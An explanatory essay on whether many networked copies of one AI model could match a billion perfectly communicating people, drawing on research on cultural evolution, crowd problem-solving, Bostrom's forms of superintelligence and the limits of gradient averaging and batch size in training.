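# Could one networked AI system match the collective intelligence of a billion people?

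## The comparison between a billion people and one AI system

Collective intelligence is the ability of a group to do better than its best member alone. Research fields, companies and Wikipedia's volunteer editors all show it, but they lose much of what their members know as it passes from one person to another. In a thought experiment without that loss, a billion people work on one problem, and each learns at once whatever any of the others finds out. Would they solve it much faster than a few thousand skilled people? And could a single AI system, run as many connected copies, do as well as the billion?

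Nobody has ever put a billion workers on one problem. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what could follow human-level AI, estimates that entire specialised research fields contain some tens of thousands of people. A billion is more than ten thousand times that. The instant sharing is even further from reality than the headcount. Suppose each person made one discovery a day and described it so clearly that a stranger could absorb it in a minute. Reading a single day's discoveries would take one person about 1,900 years without a break. Faster networks would not help, because the delay is in the reading. Instant sharing would require knowledge to pass between brains without anyone reading or listening, and human brains have no way to do that.

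Software comes closer, because an engineer can copy a program's stored state exactly, so the thousandth copy starts with everything the first had learned. There might also be enough copies. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Better hardware contributes a factor of 1.5, more investment 2.5 and more efficient algorithms 3, which multiply to a little over 11. Ten years of tenfold growth would multiply effective compute by ten billion, so for every copy of an AI model running today, there could be more copies than there are people. That holds only if the trends last and developers use the extra computing power to run more copies of today's models, though they may well prefer to use it for larger ones.

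### Models, copies and agents

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a program that calculates with them. The weights store what the model learned in training. The model reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and produces them one at a time, each depending on those before it. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed. New information that comes up during a job goes into the context, the text that the running copy is processing, and is lost when the job ends unless someone saves it.

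Many copies of a model can run at the same time from one set of weights. An agent is one running copy that takes actions with tools over many steps. It searches the web or runs code, reads the result and chooses the next action. Agents built on the same model start out identical, with everything that training put into the weights, but by default they don't share what they find afterward. One may find an error in a lemma that another is still using. Agents that exchange messages or files while they work form an agent team. Independent agents work on the same task without contact, and someone picks the best or most common answer at the end.

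### When a group does better than its best member

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, put the definition of collective intelligence into a formula:

g(f₁, …, fₙ, I) > max fᵢ(x)

Here x is the problem, fᵢ(x) is what member i produces alone, I is the interaction structure (who reads whom and what can pass between them), and g is what the whole group produces. The formula requires scoring the group and its members on a common scale. Because the right-hand side is a maximum, a committee that does better than its average member but worse than its best has no collective intelligence in this sense.

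The bar is even higher for copies of one model. Suppose a single copy solves a problem once in a hundred tries. If a hundred copies try it independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. A team of a hundred agents that solved the problem half the time would do far better than one copy but worse than a hundred independent copies, provided that someone could recognise the right answer.

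Li and colleagues point out that agents that never read each other's output are effectively independent, however capable each one is. They found nearly this situation on MoltBook, a social network for AI agents with more than two million members. They planted posts there that contained hidden tests: very hard exam questions, puzzles whose pieces were scattered across several contributions, and simple counting games. The network did far worse on the exam questions than a single leading model working alone. Most of the posts got no replies, even when the task was only to count. Agents that did join in often put the scattered pieces together correctly, so the network failed mostly because too few agents took part. This is good evidence that adding agents achieves nothing by itself, but weak evidence about copies that engineers have set to work on a common task, since the agents on MoltBook had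 no particular reason to answer.

The definition in *Superminds Test* also requires that the group have no preset hierarchy or protocol. That suits a study of spontaneous behaviour on a social network, but it would be odd to require it of a billion people, because human groups owe much of their intelligence to protocols. In the short essay *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) counts scientific journals, anonymous peer review and the patent system among the ways to raise collective intelligence. The comparison makes more sense if both sides may organise themselves as well as they can.

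The formula also differs from the thought experiment in that it compares a group with its own members, to show whether pooling adds anything, rather than with another group. A networked AI system could beat the billion people without any collective intelligence if a single copy were good enough. It could also gain a great deal from pooling and still do worse than the people.

### When many copies count as one system

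A networked AI system is many running copies of one model, or of a few models, that exchange information and work toward one goal. Sharing the same weights is not enough. Millions of people talk to copies of the same model on any given day, but those copies have no common goal and usually no information passes between the conversations. The agents on MoltBook can communicate with each other, but they also lack a common goal.

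Bostrom gave a good deal of weight to a shared goal in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He describes a "copy clan", a group of identical or almost identical programs with one aim, in a passage reproduced in Pollock's page of annotated extracts, also titled *Superintelligence*. Human organisations waste effort because it is nearly impossible to give a large number of people exactly the same purpose, and a copy clan would avoid that problem. Genewein and colleagues also allow that a single superintelligence might consist of millions of copies acting in parallel.

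Whether networked copies of an AI count as one system is partly a matter of convention. Copies that swap a summary once a day are less of a unit than copies that pool every result as it comes in. Groups of people also vary in how closely they share information, and it is still normal to ask what a company or a research field can do.

### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom's book distinguishes three ways in which an intellect could far exceed the human one. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Speed superintelligence* describes the first as a system that can do what a human mind can do, only much faster. The EA Forum also defines collective superintelligence, as a large number of smaller intellects whose joint performance across many very general domains vastly outstrips that of any existing cognitive system. Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and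 "qualitatively much more intelligent", according to the EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence*. Bostrom compares it to the distance between people and other animals, such as chimpanzees, which could not do algebra however many or however quick they were.

The billion people are a pure case of the collective form, since the thought experiment makes none of them faster or cleverer. The AI system is a mixed case, because its copies may run at many times human speed and each may also be better than a person at the task. If the AI system outperforms the people, the reason could be the speed or ability of its individual copies rather than the network.

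A reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, *Superintelligence 5*, compares adding more minds with speeding one up. Adding minds helps only where people can split the task into parts, requires more communication, and never produces a single worker as quick as a fast mind. For example, a person who ran at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. This suggests that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can. The obvious objection is that people in a group know different things and approach a problem differently, but according to the guide, one fast system could try varied approaches in turn. That may be right, but it assumes that the system does vary its approach, and whether copies of one model do so needs to be measured.

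Bostrom thought that some problems would stay out of reach of a "loosely integrated" collective. In another of Pollock's extracts, he describes them as problems with many interlocking parts and no steps that anyone could check separately, so that no one can solve them piece by piece. He suggests that these include some scientific breakthroughs and perhaps the old questions of philosophy. It is much less clear that the limit would apply to a billion people who learned everything from each other at once, because they would be about as tightly integrated as a group can get. Bostrom also thought that, although the forms differ in what they can do directly, any of them could in time build the others. A collective could do so by first working out how to make better minds.

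### Three tests of "match"

To say that an AI system matches a billion people could mean at least three things.

Matching a billion people could mean reaching the same answer they would eventually reach, but sooner. The measure is the ratio of the time people take to the time the system takes, so a system can score well without producing any idea that would surprise an expert.

An AI system could also outperform the human group by solving harder problems, ones that the group would not solve in any reasonable time. Speed would not matter in this comparison. Evidence for this kind of advantage would be a result that people had sought and failed to find, such as the proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow that AI agents produced in 2026.

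Collective intelligence could also mean a wider range of knowledge than any one person has. A billion people know different trades and languages, as well as local details such as how one particular boiler behaves. A system would match them in this sense if, across all subjects, it could answer any question that at least one of them could answer. An encyclopedia does fairly well by this standard, even though it can't solve problems.

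A real system can pass one of these tests and fail another. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, plays better than any human being but can do nothing else, so Genewein and colleagues don't count it as a superintelligence. Their standard combines all three tests. On virtually every kind of task, the system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and it must take perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The experts may use only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could first build a superintelligence and then hand it the problem. The comparison with a billion people needs a similar rule, and the simplest is that the people work without AI.

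Even that standard is far below what a billion people could achieve with perfect sharing, and no one can test the human side of either comparison. Researchers can measure smaller groups of people and of agents, and see how the results change as the groups grow.

All three tests also leave out judgement about what is worth doing. Bostrom imagined an organisation of extremely well-coordinated workers that could invent most technologies and run most businesses, but still got a few of the largest questions wrong and collapsed. He called it a collective superintelligence without calling it wise.

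### The main positions

The oldest argument for the AI system is that its copies can share what they learn. Bostrom wrote in 2009 that each new copy of an artificial mind could start life with all the knowledge its predecessors had gathered, which no human child can do. Genewein and colleagues add that copies of one model could pool their gradients, the small weight changes computed from data during training, while human culture can only share what people can put into speech and writing.

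The best-known image comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He meant a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies that could work separately or together at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. At 100 times human speed, ten million copies would do as many hours of thinking as a billion people. In January 2026, Amodei repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* and asked readers to picture 50 million such geniuses. The headline of a Fortune report, *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), credited every AI cluster with that much brainpower, which turns an analogy into a forecast. Later that year, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the country would probably arrive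 if AI kept improving with computing power for another year or two. He has been more careful about what it would achieve. He guessed that it could fit 50 to 100 years of biology into 5 to 10, but was "very skeptical" of a century's progress in one year, because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

*From AGI to ASI* treats a collective of AI agents as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. The others are larger models, new kinds of algorithm and AI that improves AI. Many human-level agents might coordinate through markets or under central direction, and in the extreme case all of them would be copies of one base agent. An AI chief executive could, almost literally, talk to every employee, so the organisation would need fewer layers of management. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether such a uniform group would gain anything like what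 human groups gain from having different specialists.

Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, doubts that research can absorb so many workers. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), he argues that a million AI researchers help only as far as someone can divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results, and that the tools available at the time limit how far this can be done. He grants that copies starting with identical weights and contexts should be much easier to coordinate than people, and that this could allow a large one-time jump, but he does not think the jump would remove the limit. He still expects that automated research will probably bring a technological explosion, though perhaps later than the usual models predict.

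## How people pool what they know

Before a group can use a piece of knowledge, one of its members has to acquire it. *Innovation in the collective brain* (Muthukrishna and Henrich, 2016) traces most new knowledge to lucky accidents, new combinations of existing ideas and small improvements. Charles Goodyear learned how to toughen rubber when some of it touched a hot stove. He recognized the accident's value because he had dealt with a rubber company and knew what was wrong with its product. A discoverer then has to put the discovery into words, which isn't always possible, and other people have to reconstruct it from those words.

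### From one head to another

Speech is a slow way to share information. Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, found that spoken languages all carry about 39 bits of information per second. They measured how many syllables per second 170 people spoke, ten for each of 17 languages, when reading 15 short texts with the same content in every language. From separate collections of written text, they estimated how much information a syllable carries, which depends on how hard it is to predict. A syllable carries five bits if the listener has to guess between 32 equally likely possibilities, according to CNRS, the French research organisation behind the study (*Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, 2019). A Basque syllable carries 4.8 bits and a Vietnamese one 8.0, but people speak faster in languages whose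 syllables carry less, so the information rates are similar. On average, people spoke 6.63 syllables per second and conveyed 39.15 bits per second.

At that speed, reading a book aloud takes most of a working day. A book of 100,000 words, averaging 1.5 syllables each, has 150,000 syllables. At 6.63 syllables per second, reading it takes about 22,600 seconds, or 6.3 hours, and transmits just under 900,000 bits. A home internet connection of 100 million bits per second could carry as much in under a hundredth of a second. The 6.3-hour figure is too low for real reading because Coupé and colleagues left out all pauses longer than 150 milliseconds. A narrator who reads 150 words a minute needs about 11 hours.

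Telling a billion people something takes no longer than telling one person, if they all listen to the same broadcast. But listening, like reading, is limited by time. Someone who listened to continuous speech for eight hours a day for fifty years would get through about 23,000 books, while a large university library has millions.

Listeners have to build an idea out of the words they hear and what they already know, so people learn faster when they have the right background. Muthukrishna and Henrich give the example of discrete mathematics, which makes programming easier to learn. A research paper is nearly useless to a reader without the relevant training, and in many fields that training takes longer than it used to.

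People get around these limits by specialising. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues point out in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016) that blacksmiths and carpenters don't have to master every skill, so they can spend their time on a few difficult ones. The society then knows more in total, although fewer people know each thing. But when a problem needs knowledge from several specialists, someone has to combine it, and groups often overlook a fact that only one member knows.

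Writing preserves knowledge after the people who had it die, and institutions help others decide what to believe. In *What makes us smart*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) say that political, legal and scientific institutions can turn "mindless mobs into wise crowds". Institutions can also hinder the sharing of knowledge. Bostrom counted the patent system among the aids to collective intelligence, but Muthukrishna and Henrich warn that patents can encourage secrecy and keep ideas apart. They cite research on drug patents in 92 countries which suggests that patent protection helps innovation only up to a point.

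### The collective brain

Muthukrishna and Henrich call a society and its social networks a "collective brain". They argue that inventions don't depend on rare geniuses, just as thoughts don't depend on particular neurons. At least 22 people built incandescent light bulbs before Edison and Swan, who usually get the credit. Darwin and Wallace independently arrived at the theory of natural selection after reading the same essays by Malthus and travelling among islands. If ideas already in circulation make a discovery likely, it matters less who makes it, and a society that brings more ideas together should discover more.

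Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, had put part of this argument into a mathematical model in 2004. In each generation, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most of the copies are worse than the original, but a few are better, and the best of them becomes the example for the next generation. The average skill changes in each generation by

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here N is the number of people who learn from each other, α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and β is how widely the copies vary. A larger population is more likely to produce an exceptionally good copy. The skill survives only in a population of more than about 620 if α is seven times β, or more than about 12,400 if α is ten times β. In a smaller population, the skill declines from one generation to the next even though nobody has become less intelligent.

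The formula uses the logarithm of population, so adding people helps much less when the group is already very large. If copying were so good that α was zero, ten thousand people would gain 9.8β per generation and a billion would gain 21.3β. A group a hundred thousand times larger would therefore improve only 2.2 times as fast. However, the formula was not designed for a billion people, and it leaves out specialisation and the combining of ideas. Muthukrishna and Henrich cite data from cities that suggest a greater benefit from size. Large cities produce more patents per inhabitant than small ones, as they would if people came up with new ideas by combining existing ones. But inventive people also move to large cities, which would produce the same pattern.

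### Island toolkits and laboratory groups

Islands offer a natural test, because the sea limits how many people learn from each other. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, Kline and Boyd (2010) compared the fishing and shellfish-gathering tools of ten Pacific island societies around the time of early contact with Europeans. They counted the types of tool and the working parts in each. A stick for prying clams off a reef has one part, while a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever has 16, according to a newspaper column on the study by the science writer Matt Ridley. Larger societies had more types of tool, and more complicated ones. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 types, and Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. Between these two, each tenfold increase in population went with roughly a doubling of the number of tool types.

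Ten societies are not many, and they differed in more than size. In a laboratory, researchers can assign people to groups at random, as Derex, Beugin and colleagues did in a 2013 experiment that Ed Yong described in a news story for Nature. In groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16, 366 male students played a computer game. They watched demonstrations of how to make an arrowhead and a fishing net, which was harder to make but earned more. Each then worked alone for 15 trials. After every trial, they could see the other members' scores and study one member's procedure step by step. Larger groups were more likely to be making both tools at the end. The larger groups maintained the quality of the net and improved the arrowhead, while in small groups the net became simpler and the arrowhead never improved. Most copies were worse than the original, as in Henrich's model, but large groups were more likely to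 include someone who matched or beat it.

Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data behind this result and concluded that larger groups had actually done worse. Other experiments have also produced conflicting results. Kempe and Mesoudi, in *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, had 80 people solve jigsaw puzzles and found that larger groups did better. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), Fay and colleagues had people make paper planes after seeing the work of one, two or four predecessors. Of these three groups, only those who saw one predecessor's work made planes that flew further over the generations, and they improved about as much as people who practised alone. Seeing more planes may have overloaded people's working memory, so that they couldn't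 pick out the features worth copying. If so, these groups were limited by how much each person could take in.

The experiment in *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (Derex and Boyd, 2015) is the most informative of these because it tested reasoning and sharing separately. Derex and Boyd gave 300 students 45 minutes to combine virtual materials into tools and use them to cut logs and build a totem pole. Some students worked alone. Others worked in groups, where they could look up what the other members had made and, in most conditions, how they had made it. Derex and Boyd also ran bots that tried combinations at random.

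| Who played | Average score | Share that built a totem |
|---|---|---|
| One bot | 51 | none |
| Six bots, sharing | 99 | 0.004% |
| One person | 181 | 18% |
| Three people, sharing everything | 774 | 70% |
| Six people, seeing products but not recipes | 654 | 65% |
| Six people, sharing everything | 1,461 | 87% |
| Six people, in three partly connected pairs | 1,275 | 100% |

Fully connected groups of six did better than their extra work alone would explain. Six people put in six times as much work as one, so a group should beat an average individual even without cooperating. But 70 percent of the people in these groups scored at least 1,250, the best score among the 60 people who worked alone. When group members could see each other's products but not the recipes, they scored less than half as much, and none of them beat the best solo player.

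### Does population size explain it?

Vaesen and colleagues accept that larger groups can do better in some circumstances, but they reject population size as a general explanation of technological change. One of their objections is that Henrich's model assumes people learn from the best. In small societies, most people learn mainly from their parents. A larger population doesn't help if people learn only from their parents or copy what most people do.

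Vaesen and colleagues also dispute the example Henrich built the model to explain. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia 12,000 to 10,000 years ago, and in his account the islanders then lost complex skills because too few people were left to learn from. His critics reply that bone points are the only tool the Tasmanians are known to have given up. The islanders kept making seaworthy canoes, woven baskets and waterproof shelters, all of which are harder to make than bone points.

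Finally, they reviewed the eight studies that compared population size with at least one rival explanation, and only two found the predicted effect. One was Kline and Boyd's. The other, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013), by Collard and colleagues, reports that among 40 small food-producing groups, population size accounted for 27 percent of the variation in the number of tools and 39 percent of the variation in the number of tool parts. Neither study controlled for specialisation, which larger societies have more of. Four of the remaining six found a link only with environmental risk, such as the danger that a food source would fail.

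Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied the same year, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, that the original model already allowed for people who learn from their parents most of the time. If people copy the best performer only a fraction p of the time, the right-hand side of the formula is multiplied by p. Skills then grow or decline more slowly, but the population needed to keep them stays the same. Population size stops mattering only if p is exactly zero, and there is good evidence that people in small societies do turn to successful hunters and shamans after learning from their parents. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues also argued that most of the negative studies had measured the wrong population. Those studies used a census of one group, but the theory is about everyone who shares skills, which may include neighbouring groups.

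The reply answers the objection to the model fairly well, but it does less to support the evidence, because a theory about "everyone who shares" is hard to test where nobody has measured who shares with whom. The experiments support the narrower claim that connection can help people solve problems few could solve alone, provided they can see how others solved them and can keep up with the information.

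But more connection isn't always better. In the totem game, every member of the partly connected groups built a totem, compared with 87 percent in the fully connected ones, although their average score was slightly lower. Derex and Boyd think that the pairs explored more possibilities before they shared what they had found. Electronic Specifier's *More connectivity does not always lead to more complex technology* reports a similar result from their later game, in which players searched for a remedy against a virtual virus. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) describes a wider pattern in which dense networks do better if every improvement leads toward the same best solution, because good ideas spread quickly. If a problem has many tempting but mediocre solutions, sparser networks do better because people don't all settle on the first one. This complicates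 the thought experiment, in which a billion people share everything at once. Muthukrishna and Henrich expect that real societies are still far from being too well connected, but people with instant access to each other's minds might be much closer to that point.

### Two crowds on one problem

Laboratory groups are tiny, but people have tried a few times to get a much larger crowd to work on one hard problem. Two of the best-known attempts were in mathematics and chess.

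In February 2009, the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers used his blog to invite anyone to help find a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem. The theorem is about strings of symbols, such as the digits 1, 2 and 3. Replacing both question marks in a template like 1?3? with the same digit gives three strings, 1131, 1232 and 1333, which together form a line. The theorem implies that any selection of a fixed fraction of all possible strings, however small the fraction, must contain a complete line once the strings are long enough. Furstenberg and Katznelson had proved this in 1991 with advanced methods from another field, and Gowers wanted an elementary proof. He asked people to post small, unfinished thoughts instead of working alone.

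Gowers called the experiment the Polymath project. The first to respond were Jozsef Solymosi, a mathematician in Canada, Jason Dyer, a schoolteacher in Arizona, and Terence Tao, who like Gowers had won the Fields Medal. Over 37 days, 27 people wrote about 800 comments on the mathematics, according to an article by Gowers and the physicist Michael Nielsen in Nature that year. By then they had the main ideas of a proof for three symbols, and they soon extended it to any number. They published the proof under the joint pen name D. H. J. Polymath.

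Gowers felt that the work had gone much faster than ordinary research. He had hoped for a "massive" collaboration, but 27 people took part, and a handful of them, including Gowers and Tao, did most of the work. Anyone could join, but very few people had the training, and even they had to keep up with the discussion. The comments came to 170,000 words, which would take about 12 hours to read and far longer to understand. Nobody compared the project with the same few people working by email, so we can't tell how much the open format added.

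Between June and October 1999, Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, played one game on the internet against anyone who wanted to join the opposing side. Microsoft organised the event, and more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. They had a day for each of their moves and played the one with the most votes. Kasparov won after 62 moves, but he said he had never put so much effort into a game.

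A simple vote would probably have produced much weaker play. Microsoft had appointed four young analysts to recommend moves, and participants argued about the options on a public forum. Irina Krush, a 15-year-old American, became the most influential of the four. She suggested a new idea on the tenth move, and the crowd followed her every recommendation from then until the fiftieth. She and her helpers collected the best analysis from the forum, including work by strong players and chess programs, and turned it into a line of play that others could check. Late in the game, one of her recommendations did not appear on the site in time, and the crowd voted for a weaker move.

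Krush would have been a heavy underdog against Kasparov on her own, so the crowd very likely played better than its most prominent member. But most of its 50,000 members did little more than vote. The useful work came from a much smaller number who analysed positions and the few who sorted the results. The crowd also benefited from the fact that chess players can check a suggestion by looking for a refutation. Good analysts are much harder to find and follow when nobody can tell a good idea from a bad one.

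### Where problem-solving ability lies

If networks contribute so much, perhaps the individual brain isn't very important. "To be an innovator, it's better to be social rather than smart", Muthukrishna said in LSE's *Our collective genius and why we are all getting smarter* (2016). François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, used a similar idea in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) to argue against an intelligence explosion, in which an AI system would improve itself faster and faster until it far surpassed humanity. He argued that most human intelligence is stored outside the brain, in books, tools, science and other parts of civilisation. A person raised without any of it could do very little, however good their brain was.

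Chollet also noted that most people with exceptionally high IQs lead ordinary lives, whereas they should achieve extraordinary things if the brain were the main source of a person's problem-solving ability. The brain is one part of a larger system, and he thought the other parts would soon limit the gains from improving it. Nobody has designed a mind greater than their own by thinking alone, and he argued that if such a mind is ever built, it will be the work of a whole civilisation.

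Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, published a reply that December. He agreed that a mind needs surroundings to learn from, but argued that differences between brains still matter. A chimpanzee raised in a house full of books doesn't learn to read them. Human brains do far better than those of other primates in a huge range of environments, including some that evolution never prepared them for, such as the Moon. In his view, the differences among humans are small compared with what is possible, so we can infer little from the lives of people with high IQs about a mind as far above ours as ours is above a chimpanzee's.

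The totem game offers some evidence on both arguments. Working in a group of six multiplied the bots' score by 1.9 and the humans' by 8. If sharing had helped people only as much as it helped bots, the human groups would have scored about 350 instead of 1,461. People scored 3.5 times as much as bots when both worked alone and 15 times as much when both worked in groups, so the better minds gained more from being connected. Six connected bots did worse than a single person, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that collective intelligence comes mostly from the network.

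That favours Yudkowsky on the main point, though less clearly than it appears from the numbers. The bots didn't reason at all, so the comparison shows the effect of having a mind more than the effect of having a slightly better one. The students who worked "alone" were about 19 years old and already knew that an axe can cut down a tree, which is the sort of inherited knowledge Chollet had in mind. The Polymath project and the Kasparov game have the same problem. A few people mattered far more than the rest, but they were also the best trained, so we can't separate their talent from what they had learned from others.

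Chollet has a stronger case when he says that no one gets far without other people's knowledge. But a language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, so it starts with much of the knowledge of the civilisation he describes. Even if he is right about where human ability comes from, an AI system could draw on the same source.

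## How copies of one AI model pool what they learn

When people pool what they know, they spend most of the time listening and reading. Copies of an AI model can skip much of that during training by combining the changes to their weights directly. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the founders of modern neural networks, thinks this gives digital minds a very large advantage over biological ones.

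### Hinton's argument

Hinton's *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* describes computers that would learn somewhat as brains do, by exploiting the quirks of their own hardware. They would need very little power, but what each one learned would work only on its own hardware and disappear with it, so he calls this kind of computation "mortal". A newer computer could learn what an older one knows only by imitating its outputs, a process he calls "slow and painful". Digital computers use more energy and need precise manufacturing, but the same weights run on any of them, so a model can survive the loss of every machine it has run on.

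The same AI model can run on many machines at once. Hinton explained how the copies share what they learn in an interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*. Each copy processes different data and calculates how it would change its weights to learn from that data. The copies then exchange these changes and all apply the average, so each copy learns something from data it never processed.

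A model with three weights is enough to show the procedure. Suppose copy A reads a chemistry text while copy B reads a legal one.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both copies before | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.10 |
| Change that copy A's text calls for | +0.04 | 0 | −0.02 |
| Change that copy B's text calls for | 0 | +0.06 | −0.02 |
| Average change | +0.02 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Both copies after | 0.52 | −0.17 | 0.08 |

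Copy A was never trained on the legal text, but the text still changed its second weight. Averaging halves a change that comes from only one copy and preserves the full size of a change that comes from both. Engineers can compensate for the smaller changes by taking larger steps, provided the average points in a reliable direction.

If two copies each read a different text and average their changes after every step, the result is the same, apart from rounding, as if one copy had read both texts and combined the changes itself. A thousand copies that train this way are therefore equivalent to one learner reading a thousand texts at a time. Developers have trained large models this way for years, so the argument doesn't depend on future technology.

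Hinton says this is why chatbots such as GPT-4 and Gemini can learn thousands of times more than any one person. That is about right for the amount of language they take in. Meta's Llama 3, a 2024 model, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, according to *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025). A person who listened to speech for eight hours a day for fifty years would hear about 3 billion tokens, so Llama 3 trained on about 5,000 times as much.

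### A hundred bits or a trillion

Hinton told Kantrowitz that copies with a trillion weights exchange something like a trillion bits each time they average. *Hinton*, a listener's notes on one of his lectures, gives about 100 bits for a human sentence. That fits the measured rate of speech, at which 100 bits take two or three seconds to say. If anything, a trillion bits is too low, since computers often use 16 bits for each weight change, which would make the total 16 trillion. Taken at face value, these figures mean that one round of averaging carries as much information as at least ten billion sentences.

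But the number of bits that copies send is a poor guide to how much they learn. Suppose a copy reads one sentence containing 100 bits of information and then sends a trillion weight changes. It calculated all the changes from that sentence and from weights the other copies already have, so the others can't learn more than 100 new bits about the world from them.

The weights can also hold only a limited amount. Morris and colleagues measured this limit by training small models on random strings of tokens, which contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only if it has memorised them. The researchers used larger and larger sets of strings until the amount the models memorised stopped growing, at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

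Other measurements give different figures, though all are small. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the range at 2 to 4 bits per weight, and the lower figure comes from a test on made-up facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits in a test with random labels. Morris and colleagues measured capacity in models with at most 7 million weights, so applying their result to a model with a trillion weights is a long extrapolation. If it holds, that model could store 3.6 trillion bits. A single round of averaging at 16 bits per weight sends more than four times as much, so most of the traffic can't be knowledge.

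A better estimate starts from the text that the copies read. A large training run might use 17 million tokens per round, which carry about 110 million bits and would take about 33 days to read aloud without a break. So each copy gains at most the content of about a million sentences per round, roughly a ten-thousandth of what Hinton's figures suggest. That is still a lot for each copy to gain at once while reading only its own share of the text.

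Even this comparison slightly undervalues human speech, because people choose what to say. A mechanic who mentions that a valve sticks in cold weather may convey the result of a week's work in 100 bits. Most sentences in a training batch contain nothing so useful, and for a hard problem, one good hint could matter more than a million ordinary sentences.

The storage limit also restricts what copies can share. The 8 billion weights of the smaller Llama 3 have room for about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 500 tokens it read, so it must have lost nearly all the particulars. Morris and colleagues found that once the data exceed a model's capacity, the model memorises less about individual examples and begins to learn general patterns. This is often better for solving problems than perfect recall, since a method for adding numbers takes up much less room than a long list of sums. But a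 fact that one copy came across only once may well be lost, although in the thought experiment it would reach everyone. Averaging is much better at spreading what many copies find repeatedly.

### How many copies can learn together

Each copy estimates the gradient from a small sample of text. Averaging many estimates cancels out some of their errors. Eventually the average is almost exact, and adding another thousand copies barely improves it. A batch is all the text that the copies read between two updates, and the critical batch size is the size at which the returns from enlarging the batch begin to fall off.

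Before he wrote about a country of geniuses, Dario Amodei helped to work out a theory of this limit. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, derived the formula

ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + B_noise / B)

Here ΔL is how much one update improves the model, ΔL_max is the improvement from a perfect gradient, and B is the batch size. B_noise, the noise scale, is larger when different examples pull the weights in different directions. As long as B is far below B_noise, doubling the number of copies almost doubles the improvement per update. When B equals B_noise, an update achieves half of ΔL_max. Nine times as many copies would raise that to 90 percent, but adding more could never raise it above 100 percent.

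McCandlish and colleagues tested the theory on eight tasks, including image recognition and video games, and found that it predicted the largest useful batch to within about a factor of ten. The largest useful batch was generally bigger for harder tasks. OpenAI's agent for the strategy game Dota 2 trained on batches of more than a million time steps, drawn from tens of thousands of parallel games. This suggests that more copies can usefully pool their experience when they learn by acting in a complicated world than when they learn simple tasks.

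In *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), Merrill, Arora and colleagues found that the usual estimate of the noise scale was several orders of magnitude too low for language models, and they measured the critical batch size directly instead. They took versions of two models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, saved at different points in training. They continued training each version with several batch sizes and compared the results after 2 billion more tokens. The largest batch that did no noticeable harm was close to zero at the start of training, then grew quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or 17 million tokens. Presumably almost any text teaches a new model the same basic lessons, such as which words are common, while a model further into training learns different things from different texts.

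If each copy reads one document per round, about 4,000 copies can learn together efficiently. The figure in Hinton's abstract, "thousands of identical digital agents", is therefore about right, but a billion would be far too many. As a rough illustration, suppose the noise scale in the 2018 formula is 4,096 documents. Then 4,096 copies would make half the maximum progress per update, and adding the other 999,995,904 would at most double it. Merrill and colleagues define the turning point differently from McCandlish and colleagues, so the real gain might be somewhat larger, but it would still be tiny compared with the number of extra copies.

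The limit rises with the amount of training data but hardly at all with model size, a pattern that *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) also describes. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a rule from earlier experiments that puts the critical batch at 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens, where D is the number of tokens in the whole training run. For 15 trillion tokens, the rule gives a batch of about 36 million. Ten times as much data raises the limit only about threefold. A billion copies reading 4,096 tokens each would need a training run of about 10²⁴ tokens, tens of billions of times as many as Llama 3 had. The rule isn't reliable at that scale, but it gives an idea of how slowly the limit grows.

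All of this applies to copies that average their changes into one set of weights. A billion copies could still work on different parts of a problem or try different approaches to it, and the critical batch size would not affect how well that worked.

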